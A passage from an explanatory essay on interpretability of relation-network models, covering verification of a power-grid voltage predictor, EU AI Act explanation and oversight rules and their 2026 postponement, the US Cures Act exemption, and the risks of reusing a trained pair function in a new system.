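| 39 junctions | 89.8% | 71.7% | 71.6% | 20.0 s |
| 118 junctions | 91.9% | 76.8% | 76.6% | 21.3 s |

(Tumlin and colleagues define these percentages as shares of 100 test cases, but 99.3% of 100 isn't a whole number. They probably count individual voltages.)

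The checks are fast because each prediction depends only on nearby junctions. On the largest grid, a typical check involved 15 to 35 of the 118 junctions. At 160 units per junction, that is 2,400 to 5,600 units, compared with millions in the Relation Network for pictures.

These proofs are less reassuring than they look because they concern the predicted voltage, which may differ from the real one. A network that always predicted the normal voltage would pass every check despite being useless, while one that correctly predicted a dangerous voltage would fail. The proofs also assume that the grid's layout stays the same, so they don't cover a broken line. Both the accuracy tests and the proofs are therefore needed, but neither shows how the network would behave after an unfamiliar failure.

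The relation vectors also remain unexplained. Each one adds a weighted sum of the line's properties to the numbers of the junction at the other end. In the first layer, for example, one entry could be a junction's power plus a weighted sum of two electrical properties of the line. That sum has no obvious physical meaning, and it isn't the power flowing along the line, which depends on the voltages at both ends. An engineer could use the proofs without knowing what the vectors mean, but would have trouble working out why a particular prediction was wrong.

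### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has three articles that bear on explanation. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It also requires providers to supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, which includes being able to interpret and override its output and to stop the system. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to decisions that seriously affect them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

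These articles require usable information about the system and its decisions, but they don't require anyone to know what a relation vector stands for. Test results, clear instructions and experiments with altered inputs could provide much of this information, although regulators and courts may disagree about how much is enough.

Articles 13 and 14 don't apply yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to areas such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

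Article 86 may already apply, because it was originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026 and is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk were also postponed, so its practical effect before December 2027 is unclear.

Some systems may avoid the requirements altogether. Soares (2026) reported warnings about this in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, before the change became law. Legal 500 confirms that a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A diagnostic module that a company starts selling to private clinics in July 2028 might therefore never have to meet Articles 13 and 14. In the law blog post *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) makes the opposite criticism, that the amendment only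 bought time and did little about overregulation.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 gives some developers a reason to make their software explainable. It exempts certain software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device if the doctors can independently review the basis for the advice. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a module for reading scans would need the usual evidence of safety and effectiveness. This requirement is closer to the testing position than to Rudin's.

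### Reusing a module in another system

If a pair function g works well in one product, a company might want to reuse it in another. The original test results don't support this, because training fitted g and f to each other.

Suppose two teams train modules to count the pairs that match in shape and in colour, and both modules are always right. For the earlier scene of four objects, the first module's pooled vector is (3, 1). The second module mixes the two counts into (7, 4), and its readout network undoes the mixing. If someone connects the first module's pair function to the second module's readout network, the result will be 3 − 1 = 2 same-shape pairs and 2 × 1 − 3 = −1 same-colour pairs, a nonsensical answer even though both parts came from modules that were always right.

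Training a new readout network for the old pair function avoids this problem but not others. The pair function may have discarded information the new task needs, such as what the objects are made of. It may also assign a match to one order of a pair or the other based on irrelevant features, which can cause wrong answers if the new system keeps a separate sum for each object. Testing the original system's answers could not have revealed this fault.

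On the testing view, reuse is like prescribing a drug for a different disease, so the whole new system needs testing. A pair function with a known meaning could make some of this testing unnecessary. Suppose its developer guarantees that it returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, with an error of at most e for any pair of objects of a stated kind. Counting the matching pairs among 12 objects means adding 66 outputs, so the total error is at most 66e. Rounding gives the right count if this total is below 0.5, so e must be below about 0.0076. With 100 objects, there are 4,950 pairs, so e must be below about 0.0001.

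Engineers could use this guarantee in any system that counts matches, without knowing anything about the original readout network. The first product's overall accuracy couldn't support the same calculation, because it doesn't limit the error for a single pair. The guarantee would cover only the stated kind of object. If the new product used a different camera, for example, the developer would have to check the pair function again.

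The company would also have to track its changes. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* defines accountability as being able to trace every decision to a specific model version. For a reused module, the record should identify the versions of the image network, the pair function and the readout network, because retraining any one of them can invalidate tests of the combination.
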